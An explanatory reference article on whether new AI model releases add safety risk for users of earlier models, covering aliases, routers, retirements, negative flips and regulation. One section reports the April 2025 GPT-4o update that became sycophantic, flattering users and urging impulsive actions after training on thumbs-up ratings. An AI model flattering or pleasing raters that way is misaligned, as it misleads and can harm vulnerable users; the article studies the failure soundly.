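# Safety risks of new multimodal model releases for users of earlier models

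## New versions, earlier models and what counts as a new risk

A multimodal model is an AI model that works with more than one kind of input or output, or modality, such as text, images, audio or video. The term covers quite different products. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Models*, all the company's latest models accept text and images and answer in text. Google's July 2026 catalogue of Gemini models also included one that takes speech and answers in speech, and another that generates and edits video in conversation.

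Developers replace these models often. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol, which reads text and images, as the new everyday model in its chat app, ChatGPT. Paying subscribers can keep using the earlier GPT-5.6 until OpenAI retires it from the app on 23 December, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026). Many users objected. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) describes fans who think the replacement is inferior, and some users in Infobae's report complained that the new model loses nuance when it writes.

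Those complaints are mostly about style and usefulness. Whether a release makes users of the earlier model less safe is a separate question. The answer depends on which model each person ends up using, which is hard to establish. Risk here means the chance that using a model leads to harm, for instance through dangerous medical advice or encouragement of self-harm.

### Versions, names and defaults

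A model version is one trained state of a model, with its own weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds). The earlier model is the version a person was using when a newer one came out. A new version may keep the old name, so a familiar name is weak evidence that the model hasn't changed.

Developers send requests to a provider's models through an API, and each request includes a model name. Some names refer to a snapshot, a version whose weights stay fixed until the provider retires it. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer snapshot. OpenAI's alias `chat-latest` follows the model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* records the alias's release on 28 May 2026 and updates on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October, so a developer who adopted it at release had their model replaced three times in under five months without changing any code.

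A model name with a date usually refers to a snapshot, but a name without a date can also refer to one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to pair dated snapshots with undated aliases. For example, `claude-sonnet-4-5` pointed to the most recent dated snapshot of that model. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, the undated name has itself been the snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that such names lead to the newest version. Google's aliases ending in `latest`, by contrast, do switch with every release.

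The default model is the one a person gets without choosing. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, it became the default for everyone logged in to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A new model does not always become the default. On 23 November 2026, Google added Gemini 4 Neon to CodeMender, its tool for finding and fixing flaws in code, but kept Gemini 3.8 Flash as the default, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. CodeMender users who changed no settings would not have noticed a difference.

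Even the default may be several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the release's safety document, describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones and a router, which is software that selects the model that answers each message. Smaller versions take over once a user reaches a usage limit. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model. The small model that stood in for GPT-5.4 Thinking in 2026 did not appear in ChatGPT's menu, although OpenAI had said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

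Retirement is the date after which a provider no longer serves a model in a given product. The date can differ between the app and the API. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but OpenAI keeps two of its snapshots in the API until 14 January 2027. The response to a request for a retired model also varies. Google's cloud platform typically returns an error, which alerts the developer to the change. However, Google announced on 8 October 2026 that the Gemini API would automatically send requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

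### Four kinds of user

The provider automatically moves most people who use the default model to the new version. Their old conversations may move as well. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing chats continued on the corresponding newer model, so a person could return to a months-old chat and have a different version answer the next message. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* presents this as continuity, since the background a user has shared can carry over.

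Other people choose the old model from a menu. In ChatGPT, this option has often been limited to paying users. In May 2026, only paid users could still use o3 and GPT-4.5, two older models, and they had to go through their settings to do so. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, older models appear in an employer's or school's menu only if an administrator has enabled them and OpenAI still offers them.

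Developers who request a fixed snapshot have the most secure access to an earlier model, but even they find the retirement rules confusing. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer using the snapshot `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07` in a live product asked whether a retirement notice covered only that snapshot or also the undated alias, `gpt-5-mini`. OpenAI lists the same shutdown date for both, 11 December 2026, so switching to the alias would not have extended the developer's access.

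Other users have their model chosen for them by a third-party product and may never learn which one it is. A customer of Replit, a platform for building software, asked on its forum whether Replit used a fixed snapshot or the alias (*Which version of GPT-40 is used in Replit's AI integrations?*). The customer was planning a project around the answer and had no way to look it up. Employees and students can be in a similar position. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* explains that administrators control which models they can use and set the workspace default.

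A person can belong to several of these groups, for example by using the newest model on their phone and an older one built into software at work.

### The argument and what it needs

There is a short argument that none of this should worry anybody:

(A) After a release, each user either keeps the earlier model or moves to the new one.

(B) Those who keep it face the same risk, because it has not changed.

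(C) Those who move get a model at least as safe.

(D) So the release adds no risk for anyone.

It is a reasonable starting point, though the three premises assume more than they seem to. If they are true and "risk" means the same thing throughout, users of the earlier model face no new risk. Providers also make statements that support (C). OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the page where the company announces retirements, opens by linking them to the launch of "safer and more capable models".

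Premise (A) holds only if the two options cover everybody. A router can send one message to an older model and the next to a newer one, so the premise works better for messages than for people, because each message goes either to the earlier version or to a later one. Applying it to messages still leaves out anyone who quits, or who leaves for a rival's model that the developer never compared with its own. "Keeps" must also mean keeping the version, not just the name. A developer whose requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now reach Gemini 3.8 Flash has changed versions, even if their code still names the old one.

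Premise (B) requires more than fixed weights. Anthropic guarantees that the weights behind a model name stay the same, but warns that the surrounding infrastructure can change, including the request router, the safety classifiers (filters that screen for dangerous content) and the sampling logic, which picks each next piece of text from the options the model has scored. Such updates occasionally produce small differences in behaviour. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It kept both model names and advised developers who send images to run their evaluations again. That change was an improvement, but it shows that a model's performance can change from one day to the next under the same name. Premise (B) also requires conditions outside the model to stay the same, including who uses it, what they ask and how skilled attackers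 are.

Supporting premise (C) requires comparing the two versions on the same tests, in every modality that people will use. The result must also hold for each group of users that moves to the new version. A new version can do better on average and still fail in some cases that the old one handled correctly. Researchers call these errors negative flips. Good intentions before release are not enough to support the premise either. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model within a week because automated monitoring had picked up more content flags. More flags don't necessarily mean more harm, but OpenAI evidently thought the increase was serious enough to reverse the update.

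The conclusion, (D), is broader than its premises because it covers "anyone", while they cover only users. Someone whose face appears in a fabricated video may never have used the app that made it. The premises also compare using one model with using another but leave out the switch itself, which could cause harm even if both models were equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges that a transition can affect people emotionally, especially those who relied on a familiar model in stressful moments, and refers them to crisis support.

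### Three senses of "new risk"

People who disagree about whether a release creates a new risk may mean different things by the term. It can mean a kind of harm that was impossible before. For example, a model with audio output may be able to fake a recording of someone's voice, which its text-only predecessor could not do. It can also mean a higher rate of a known harm, such as more conversations that contain dangerous medical advice. Or it can mean a known harm that users can now avoid by switching to a safer option, even though the old model may be no more dangerous than it was before the release.

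The table applies these senses to three imaginary users. The figures are invented and count harmful conversations per 100,000.

| Imaginary user | New kind of harm? | Higher rate? | Newly avoidable harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the old model, where the rate remains 20; the new model's rate is 15 | No | No | Yes, a difference of 5 |
| Moves from a rate of 20 to a rate of 15, but 1 of the 15 involves a fake voice that the old model could not produce | Yes | No | No |
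| Moves from a rate of 20 to a rate of 23, with the same modalities, and cannot go back | No | Yes | No |

A user who stays with the earlier model is a difficult case for the argument. Premises (A), (B) and (C) can all be true of that person, yet the release still makes it possible to avoid 5 harmful conversations per 100,000 that nobody could avoid before. A user who moves to the new model and encounters the fake voice raises a different problem, because (C) is true of the total but false of the fake voice. Whether a drop from 20 to 15 makes up for a harm that did not previously exist depends on how bad that harm is, which a count doesn't measure.

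An avoidable harm does not seem to be a new risk if risk means the person's odds, which have not changed. But who can avoid the harm affects who ought to act, and that differs among the four kinds of user. A subscriber can pick the newer model from the menu, and a developer can change the model name in the code. The customer of a third-party product usually can do neither, so only the company can avoid the harm.

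### Average risk and individual risk

Of the three senses, the higher rate is the one that lends itself to arithmetic. The following identity is this reference's own bookkeeping. Suppose that everyone uses the old model before the release and that some share of them then moves. The average risk afterwards is the old model's risk for those who stay plus the new model's risk for those who move, each weighted by its share. Subtracting the old model's risk before the release gives:

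Change in average risk = (old model's risk after release − old model's risk before) + share moved × (new model's risk − old model's risk after release)

Under premise (B), the first bracket is zero, and under premise (C), the second is zero or negative. If both premises are right, the average cannot rise.

In an invented example, the old model produces 20 harmful conversations per 100,000 before the release and 22 after it, the new model produces 15, and 80% of users move to the new one. The first bracket is 22 − 20 = 2. The second is 15 − 22 = −7, and 80% of that is −5.6. The sum is −3.6, so the average falls from 20 to 16.4. A developer could truthfully announce a safer service, but the 20% of users who stayed face 2 more harmful conversations per 100,000, so (D), the claim that the release adds no risk for anyone, is false.

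Whether the average rises or falls can depend on the share of users who move. With these rates, the average falls only if more than two sevenths of users (about 29%) move. If only 20% move, it rises slightly, by 2 − 1.4 = 0.6.

Premise (C) is also ambiguous once (B) fails. If the new model had a rate of 21 instead of 15, it would be safer than the old model is now (22) but less safe than the old model was before the release (20). People who moved to the new model would be right to do so, but they would still be worse off than before the release.

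The identity measures how much the average changed but doesn't show why. If the old model's rate would have risen from 20 to 22 anyway, for example because people had shared new ways around its safeguards, then the release did not cause that increase, and its own effect on the average is −5.6. Attributing the increase to the release requires knowing what the old model's rate would have been without it.

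It is also a rate per conversation, so it does not reflect changes in exposure, meaning how many people encounter a hazard, how often and for how long. If the new model were popular enough to raise the number of conversations by 30%, a rate of 16.4 per 100,000 would mean about 21.3 harmful conversations for every 20 before, so total harm would rise even though the average fell. Finally, the calculation assumes that people who switch models and people who stay would experience the same rate of harm on a given model. If the two groups use the old model differently, part of the gap between 22 and 15 comes from the users and not from the models.

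## When users of an earlier model are moved to the new one

Under premise (A), users either keep the earlier model or move to the new one. A provider can change which version a person uses by setting a new default, pointing an alias at a newer snapshot, letting a router choose, or retiring the old version. How much warning people get, and whether they can go back, depends on the method.

### A new default

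The provider decides when the default model changes and tends to announce the change on the day it begins. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI began moving paying ChatGPT users to GPT-6 and said that free users and subscribers to Go, a low-cost plan, would follow starting the next day, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

Whether a subscriber was moved to GPT-6 depended on their earlier setting in the model menu. The previous model, GPT-5.6, comes in three variants: Sol for complex work, Luna for speed and low cost, and Terra in between. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6 replaced a menu entry called "Latest". Subscribers whose menu was set to Latest moved to GPT-6, while those who had explicitly picked GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on GPT-5.6.

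OpenAI's pages conflict on which model free users get. According to the release notes, they get GPT-6 Luna from 8 October, but the help page, which OpenAI last updated around the end of that month, still listed GPT-5.6 Luna. The rollout may have been slower than announced, or OpenAI may not have corrected the page. Free users could not tell from these pages whether they had been moved.

Reports also differ on GPT-6.2 Sol, which began reaching paying users on 23 November. Infobae describes it as the new default, while Mondo's *ChatGPT dobio novi AI model* says users reach it through the Latest option. Both can be right if Latest works as it did in October. GPT-6.2 would then be the default for subscribers who left the menu on Latest and optional for those who had picked GPT-5.6 Sol. That seems the most likely reading, although the help page predates GPT-6.2's arrival in ordinary chats. unwire.hk's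 *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026) reports that Free and Go users don't get the model.

Paying users who can return to an earlier model can do so only for a limited time. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5 in November 2025, OpenAI kept the GPT-5 models in a legacy menu for three months so that people could compare the old and new models.

Free users may lose little by being unable to return to an earlier model. In August 2026 OpenAI moved them from GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Luna. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal test on financial, medical and legal prompts, answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna. If that result carries over to real use, the move left most free users better off, at least when they asked those kinds of questions. The result does not show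 how Luna treats someone in distress.

### An alias pointed at a newer snapshot

When developers use a model alias, the provider decides which version they get and when it changes. On 27 March 2025, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-4o behind the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` on the day it announced the change. It planned to offer the same improvements in a dated model only "in the coming weeks", so developers could not yet lock in the new behaviour. Anyone who disliked it could request an older dated snapshot, but that snapshot might not have matched what the alias had been serving the day before.

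OpenAI promises developers minimum notice periods before it retires a model, but these don't cover changes to which model an alias refers to. The word "latest" in a name doesn't guarantee the newest model either. In May 2026, OpenAI was still serving `gpt-5.2-chat-latest` and `gpt-5.3-chat-latest`, and it told developers using either name to switch to GPT-5.5 before a shutdown on 10 August.

Names in the ChatGPT menu can behave like aliases too. In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary chats but not in Work or Codex, its products for longer tasks and programming. A subscriber who picked GPT-5.6 Sol in July and kept that selection had a different version in ordinary chats a month later, so even an explicit choice from the menu did not keep the earlier model in the sense that premise (A) needs.

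Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected to the first version of the study, which had tested only primes. They argued that GPT-4's usual guess had changed but its ability had not, which would still be a problem for anyone whose software relied on the old behaviour.

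### A router's decision

The provider sets the router's rules and can change them, and users get no advance notice of each choice the router makes. Sometimes the switch is from the newest model to an earlier one. According to OpenAI, a subscriber to the $200 Pro plan who uses up the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro is switched automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking. The subscriber can then pick another available model or wait for the allowance to reset.

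The change that drew most attention came on 11 December 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Until then, ChatGPT's router could send a free user's harder questions to a slower reasoning model. OpenAI ended this automatic switching for free and Go users, who would now get GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, unless they selected Thinking from a menu.

OpenAI said it made the change "to maximize choice". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* interpreted it as a way to save money. The Decoder, citing WIRED, reported that the change affected hundreds of millions of people and that most users don't want to wait for a slow model. These motives are compatible, but we can't tell from them whether the change was safe.

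The safety concern was for people in distress, because the router had also sent sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) reported that this safeguard was gone and that OpenAI considered GPT-5.2 Instant good enough to handle such conversations.

That safeguard seems to have ended two months earlier. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant and said that it now did as well as GPT-5 Thinking on these questions. From then on, the router sent sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant whenever the user had selected automatic mode or a non-reasoning model. The December change may therefore have made little difference to people in acute distress. It could still have affected people whose messages the router would have classified as difficult but not sensitive.

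Was the fast model good enough? The GPT-5.2 system card from OpenAI gives the share of answers that did not break the company's content policies, on sets of difficult prompts:

| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.937 | 0.938 | 0.963 |
| Mental health | 0.684 | 0.995 | 0.915 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.785 | 0.938 | 0.955 |

GPT-5.2 Instant matches or beats GPT-5.1 Thinking, the reasoning model that a free user's message might have reached the day before, on all three tests. On these figures, the move did not raise the risk. Compared with GPT-5.2 Thinking, which free users now had to select themselves, GPT-5.2 Instant does better on mental health but fails more often on self-harm prompts (6.2% of the time against 3.7%). That gap is a newly avoidable harm in the sense used earlier, but a person thinking about self-harm is probably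 not well placed to avoid it by choosing a slower model.

OpenAI cautions that these error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Their absolute values are a poor guide to how often a typical conversation goes wrong. OpenAI also made the change itself and designed and ran the tests.

### Retirement

Users can't go back to a model once it is retired, so their main protection is the length of the notice they get. For models in the API, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, such as those tuned for chat or coding. It may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. OpenAI emails the customers affected, reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or legal compliance, and may sell some customers dedicated capacity after the shutdown. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released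 models, according to its *Model deprecations* page. Developers who need to repeat safety tests on a replacement are therefore guaranteed about a third as much time by Anthropic as by OpenAI for its generally available models.

The promised minimum notice matters most for newer modalities, because OpenAI has often offered those as previews. OpenAI lists `gpt-4o-audio-preview`, which handles sound, as an example of a model that could disappear within weeks, though it gave developers who used that model about eight months' notice.

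Premise (A) is harder to defend for video. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI told developers that it would remove its Sora 2 video models, and the API service built for them, on 24 September. It recommended a replacement for nearly every other model on its list but none for Sora 2. Because OpenAI had no newer video model to move them to, these developers had to drop the feature or go to another company, so they could take no reassurance from tests comparing one OpenAI model with the next.

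App users get less notice than developers. In May 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers 90 days' notice before retiring o3 and 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5. IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布 GPT-6.2 Sol 登陆 ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol will leave ordinary chats, Work and Codex on 23 December, about a month after the announcement and five and a half months after its launch. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Terra will leave Work and Codex the same day, but doesn't mention Luna, the variant that free users may still have.

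Along with the date, OpenAI said that it usually retires models once they are two generations behind, which frees computing capacity for newer ones. This gives subscribers a rough idea of what to expect, but it depends on what OpenAI counts as a generation. In ordinary chats, only GPT-6 came between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2. Work and Codex also had GPT-6.1, so GPT-5.6 is further behind there, yet OpenAI is retiring it from all three on the same day. If the rule holds, people who now choose GPT-6 in ordinary chats can expect to lose it some time after the next release.

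The subscribers who must move in December are leaving GPT-5.6, but the OpenAI safety figures that unwire.hk reports compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6. Showing that these subscribers will be at least as safe after the move would require comparing GPT-6.2 with GPT-5.6.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The hardest case for premise (A) is one in which users seemed to keep the model they had. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing its name, and the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including for mental health and emotional over-reliance.

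The fault came from training. OpenAI adjusts a model after its initial training partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and pleasing to users, and the relative weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves.

For this update OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so rewarding the model for their ratings probably made it more agreeable. In its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,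 OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI says it checked the update in several ways before release. The model generally did well in offline evaluations, which run it on prepared sets of prompts. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, and the results suggested that they liked it. Poor results on safety evaluations could stop a launch, but these evaluations focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. None of the checks required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time.

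OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off, and others were more concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the model because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

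The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal had trained the model to win. A version that had learned to please raters would probably score well. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but they did not depend on that feedback, which was a reason to give them more weight.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to reduce the effect quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was therefore live for everyone for about three days, and for some users for nearly five.

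About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI. Neither account includes an estimate of how many met the problem in a conversation where it could hurt them, so the extent of the harm is unknown. OpenAI, which made the mistake, also wrote both accounts, so they are not independent, although it was unusually frank in them about the decision to launch.

Someone who opened ChatGPT on 26 April saw the same model name as on the 23rd. In a notice on the 25th, OpenAI mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds" and said that they made the model more proactive. Even users who read it would have had no reason to suspect flattery. They could switch to a different model, but the menu listed GPT-4o under a single name, so only OpenAI could bring back the earlier version.

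Premise (A) still holds if these users count as having moved, which they do under the definition of a version used here, because the weights had changed. Premise (B) covers only an unchanged model, so it doesn't apply to them, even though they believed they had kept theirs. They have to rely on premise (C), that the new version is at least as safe, and by OpenAI's own account the update was less safe in at least one respect. Premise (A) can therefore be true of every message without helping a user work out which reassurance applies.

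OpenAI said afterwards that it would let behavioural problems block a launch, add sycophancy tests, try an optional early testing phase and announce even subtle updates. Its release notes became more specific. In August 2024 the company had told users that it would like to explain exactly how a new GPT-4o differed but was still researching how to do so. In March 2026 it reported that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced teaser-style phrases such as "You'll never believe".

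Explanations sometimes come late, though. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at two settings and unintentionally did the same at a third. It restored the third setting on 4 February and explained the mistake in a note that day.

### When an update counts as a new release

Legal duties can depend on whether a change to a model counts as an update or a release. California's AI law SB 53, passed in 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier model is one whose training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

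The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must explain in a published safety framework how they decide whether a change is big enough to count, which leaves a lot to their judgement.

The GPT-4o update came before the law took effect, but it is a useful test of the law's wording. The first obstacle is that outsiders can't say for certain whether GPT-4o would meet the threshold for a frontier model, because OpenAI has not published how much computation it used in training.

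Even if it did, a company applying its own criterion on 24 April would probably have concluded that no report was due. Measured by behaviour, the modification was substantial, since OpenAI withdrew it within days. But the duty to report arises at deployment, when OpenAI expected "a fairly subtle update" and didn't actively announce it.

A report might not have helped users much anyway. It has to cover matters such as the model's intended uses, the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers incidents involving weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control.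 It doesn't cover a model flattering people through mental health crises, however many people are affected. OpenAI could therefore have published a complete and truthful report on the update without mentioning sycophancy.

One argument for keeping the duty narrow is that a heavy reporting requirement for every update could delay repairs as well as mistakes. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. GPT-5 Instant kept the same name while its score on OpenAI's mental health test rose from 0.251 for the 15 August 2025 version to 0.944 for the 3 October version, according to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 system card. A rule that delayed that update would have left users with the worse version for longer.

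A reporting trigger based on measured behaviour might work better than one based on names or computation. A developer would have to publish a report whenever a score on a fixed set of safety tests rose or fell by more than some amount, though the report could come shortly after the release if the change was an urgent fix. The change to GPT-5 Instant would easily have triggered a report. The GPT-4o update probably would not have, because in April 2025 OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before release.

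## What "safer than the last version" means

Premise (C) is that people who move to the new version get a model at least as safe as the one they had. Developers support such claims with test scores, but whether the scores are enough depends on what "safer" means.

In the simplest sense, "safer than the last version" means that the new version gives fewer harmful answers overall to a fixed set of prompts. A stricter definition requires this in every harm category, so that better answers about medicine can't make up for worse ones about self-harm. A definition can also require it for every group of users, such as teenagers or people who write in Swahili. A worst-case definition requires that the most harmful answer anyone can get from the new version be no worse, and no easier to get, than the most harmful answer from the old one.

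These readings can lead to different conclusions about the same update. In an invented example, a developer runs 1,000 risky prompts through both versions. The old version handles 900 safely and the new one 930, because the new version fixes 70 failures but fails on 40 prompts that the old one handled safely. Half of the prompts are about self-harm and half about medicine, and each half contains 35 of the fixes and 20 of the new failures. One small group of users wrote 100 of the prompts. The old version handles 90 of those safely and the new one only 57, because they include all 40 new failures but only 7 of the fixes. One of the new failures is advice that could kill someone, while the old version's failures are all minor.

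| Reading | Old version | New version | Safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | 900 of 1,000 safe | 930 of 1,000 safe | Yes |
| In every harm category | Self-harm 450 of 500, medicine 450 of 500 | Self-harm 465 of 500, medicine 465 of 500 | Yes |
| For every group | Small group 90 of 100, everyone else 810 of 900 | Small group 57 of 100, everyone else 873 of 900 | No |
| In the worst case | Minor error | Potentially fatal advice | No |

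If the mix of prompts stays the same, a version that is safer in every category, or for every group, is also safer on average. But a version that is safer on average can be less safe in some categories or for some groups, and one that is safer in every category can still be less safe for some groups. Real scores can conflict too, as the GPT-5.2 figures for mental health and self-harm did.

An average can't support the argument's conclusion, (D), that the release adds no risk for anyone. Even if "safer" means safer for each group, (D) doesn't quite follow, because a person can be worse off in a group that is better off overall.

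### Negative flips

The 40 new failures in the example are negative flips. The negative flip rate is the probability that the new version is wrong, given that the old one was right:

Negative flip rate = P(new wrong | old right) = 40/900 = 4.4%

The rate is 40/90, or 44%, for the small group and zero for everyone else. The average can't show this because it depends only on the difference between fixes and flips. An update with 30 fixes and no flips would also have scored 930.

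Some researchers divide by all test cases instead, including those the old version got wrong. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition, which would give 4.0% here. The two rates differ more when the old version was often wrong, so flip rates from different studies aren't always comparable.

Training that improves a model can also break some of its good answers, because it raises performance across many examples and usually does nothing to protect a particular answer. The same weights produce all of a model's answers, so an adjustment that fixes one can break another. Several changes can also interact badly, as they did in the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

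When a developer trains a new version from scratch, some negative flips also happen by chance. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated. The second will miss about 10% of what the first got right, so the negative flip rate will be 10% even though neither model is better. Some flips are noise, because a chatbot normally chooses its words with some randomness and may handle the same prompt well once and badly the next time.

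### Attempts to prevent them

Yan and colleagues introduced the negative flip rate for image recognition in 2021, and *Regression Bugs Are in Your Model!* by Xie and colleagues applied the idea to language models the same year. Early remedies included ensembles, which combine the answers of several models. Echterhoff and colleagues explain that ensembles reduce flips by evening out differences between individual models, but take more memory to run. Another remedy was knowledge distillation, in which the new model learns partly by imitating the old one.

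MUSCLE is a more selective kind of distillation. It is for developers who adapt a general model to a task, such as summarizing conversations, by training a small set of extra weights called an adapter. When the general model changes, the developer trains a new adapter and then trains it further with both versions as teachers. Where the model in training predicts the next piece of text correctly, it learns to match the new version, and elsewhere it learns to match the old one. Echterhoff and colleagues report up to 40% fewer flips, for instance on a test of language understanding when moving from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2, so most flips remained even in the best case.

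FlipGuard, another method from 2024, applies to preference training, in which a model learns from people's judgements of which answers are better. It identifies examples on which the model has become worse during training and keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour on them. FlipGuard is more relevant to safety because preference training is one of the stages at which developers teach a model what to refuse.

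Echterhoff and colleagues also see some value in consistency when both versions are wrong, since users may have learned to work around familiar mistakes. Someone who knows that a model is unreliable about drug doses may check them elsewhere, but has no reason to start checking answers that used to be right. This is a good reason to warn people about changes, but a weak reason to preserve a dangerous answer, because new users won't know the workaround.

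### Predicting which answers will get worse

If a developer could predict which questions the old model would get right and the new one wrong, it could send them to a human reviewer or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested this idea in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (August 2026). They studied six updates across the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, whose weights anyone can download. All the models were fairly small, with 7 to 9 billion weights. The tests were two sets each of multiple-choice questions, maths problems and programming tasks. The models always chose the most probable next piece of text, which removed randomness from their answers.

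Sheng and Lu treated the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately because Llama 3 was so much stronger. The other five updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points, yet each caused flips on all six tests. The flip rate ranged from 2.6% on school maths (Qwen2.5 to Qwen3) to 55.2% on harder maths (Mistral v0.2 to v0.3), where overall accuracy still rose by 1.8 points.

A small overall gain can hide many changes in individual answers. On 3,000 exam-style questions, moving from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised accuracy by 2.1 points, or about 63 questions. But 365 answers went from right to wrong, so roughly 430 went from wrong to right.

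Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs in the models' behaviour. One was the new model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives its own answer. Others compared the two versions, for example by checking how likely the old model was to write the new model's answer. They scored each sign by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed right. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

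On the exam-style questions, the new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 at identifying flips. But that test included only questions the old model had answered correctly, and a developer running a live service often doesn't know which those are. When Sheng and Lu used confidence to distinguish flips from every other outcome across all the questions, the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

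Comparisons between versions helped more often on harder maths and programming, but no sign worked best for every task or update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one. The difficulty of a question for the old model only partly explained the flips. It predicted them fairly well on multiple choice, but on one of the programming tests it was close to guessing for most updates.

The study also simulated sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In the three cases examined, the better sign caught between 29% and 40% of the flips. But this also lost some of the new model's correct answers, and only one case showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on a programming test, or about three problems. Sheng and Lu picked the sign after seeing the results. For now, a developer who wants to know what an update broke has to rerun the cases that the old version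 handled well.

### From accuracy to safety

Most of this research measures whether answers are correct, but the arithmetic and the reasons flips occur apply equally to safety. So a higher average safety score doesn't establish premise (C) on the stricter readings. A developer also needs to keep the old version's result for each prompt, because two totals are not enough to count flips.

A 55% flip rate on maths problems is no guide to how often a new version will help with something its predecessor refused. The models tested were also small, and the companies behind the big chat apps may have better ways of preserving safe behaviour.

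Safety is also harder to grade than maths. A maths problem has a correct answer, but a reply to a person in distress has to be judged safe or unsafe, and developers often use another model to do it. If that model wrongly fails 2% of safe answers at random, about 2% of the old version's successes will look like flips from safe to unsafe, even if the new version's answers are just as safe.

The warning signs may also be less useful, since a model can be confident in a harmful answer. Another difference is that attackers search for failures and share them, so a flip that is rare in testing can become common in use.

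### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

European policymakers have had to decide when one model is as safe as another. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

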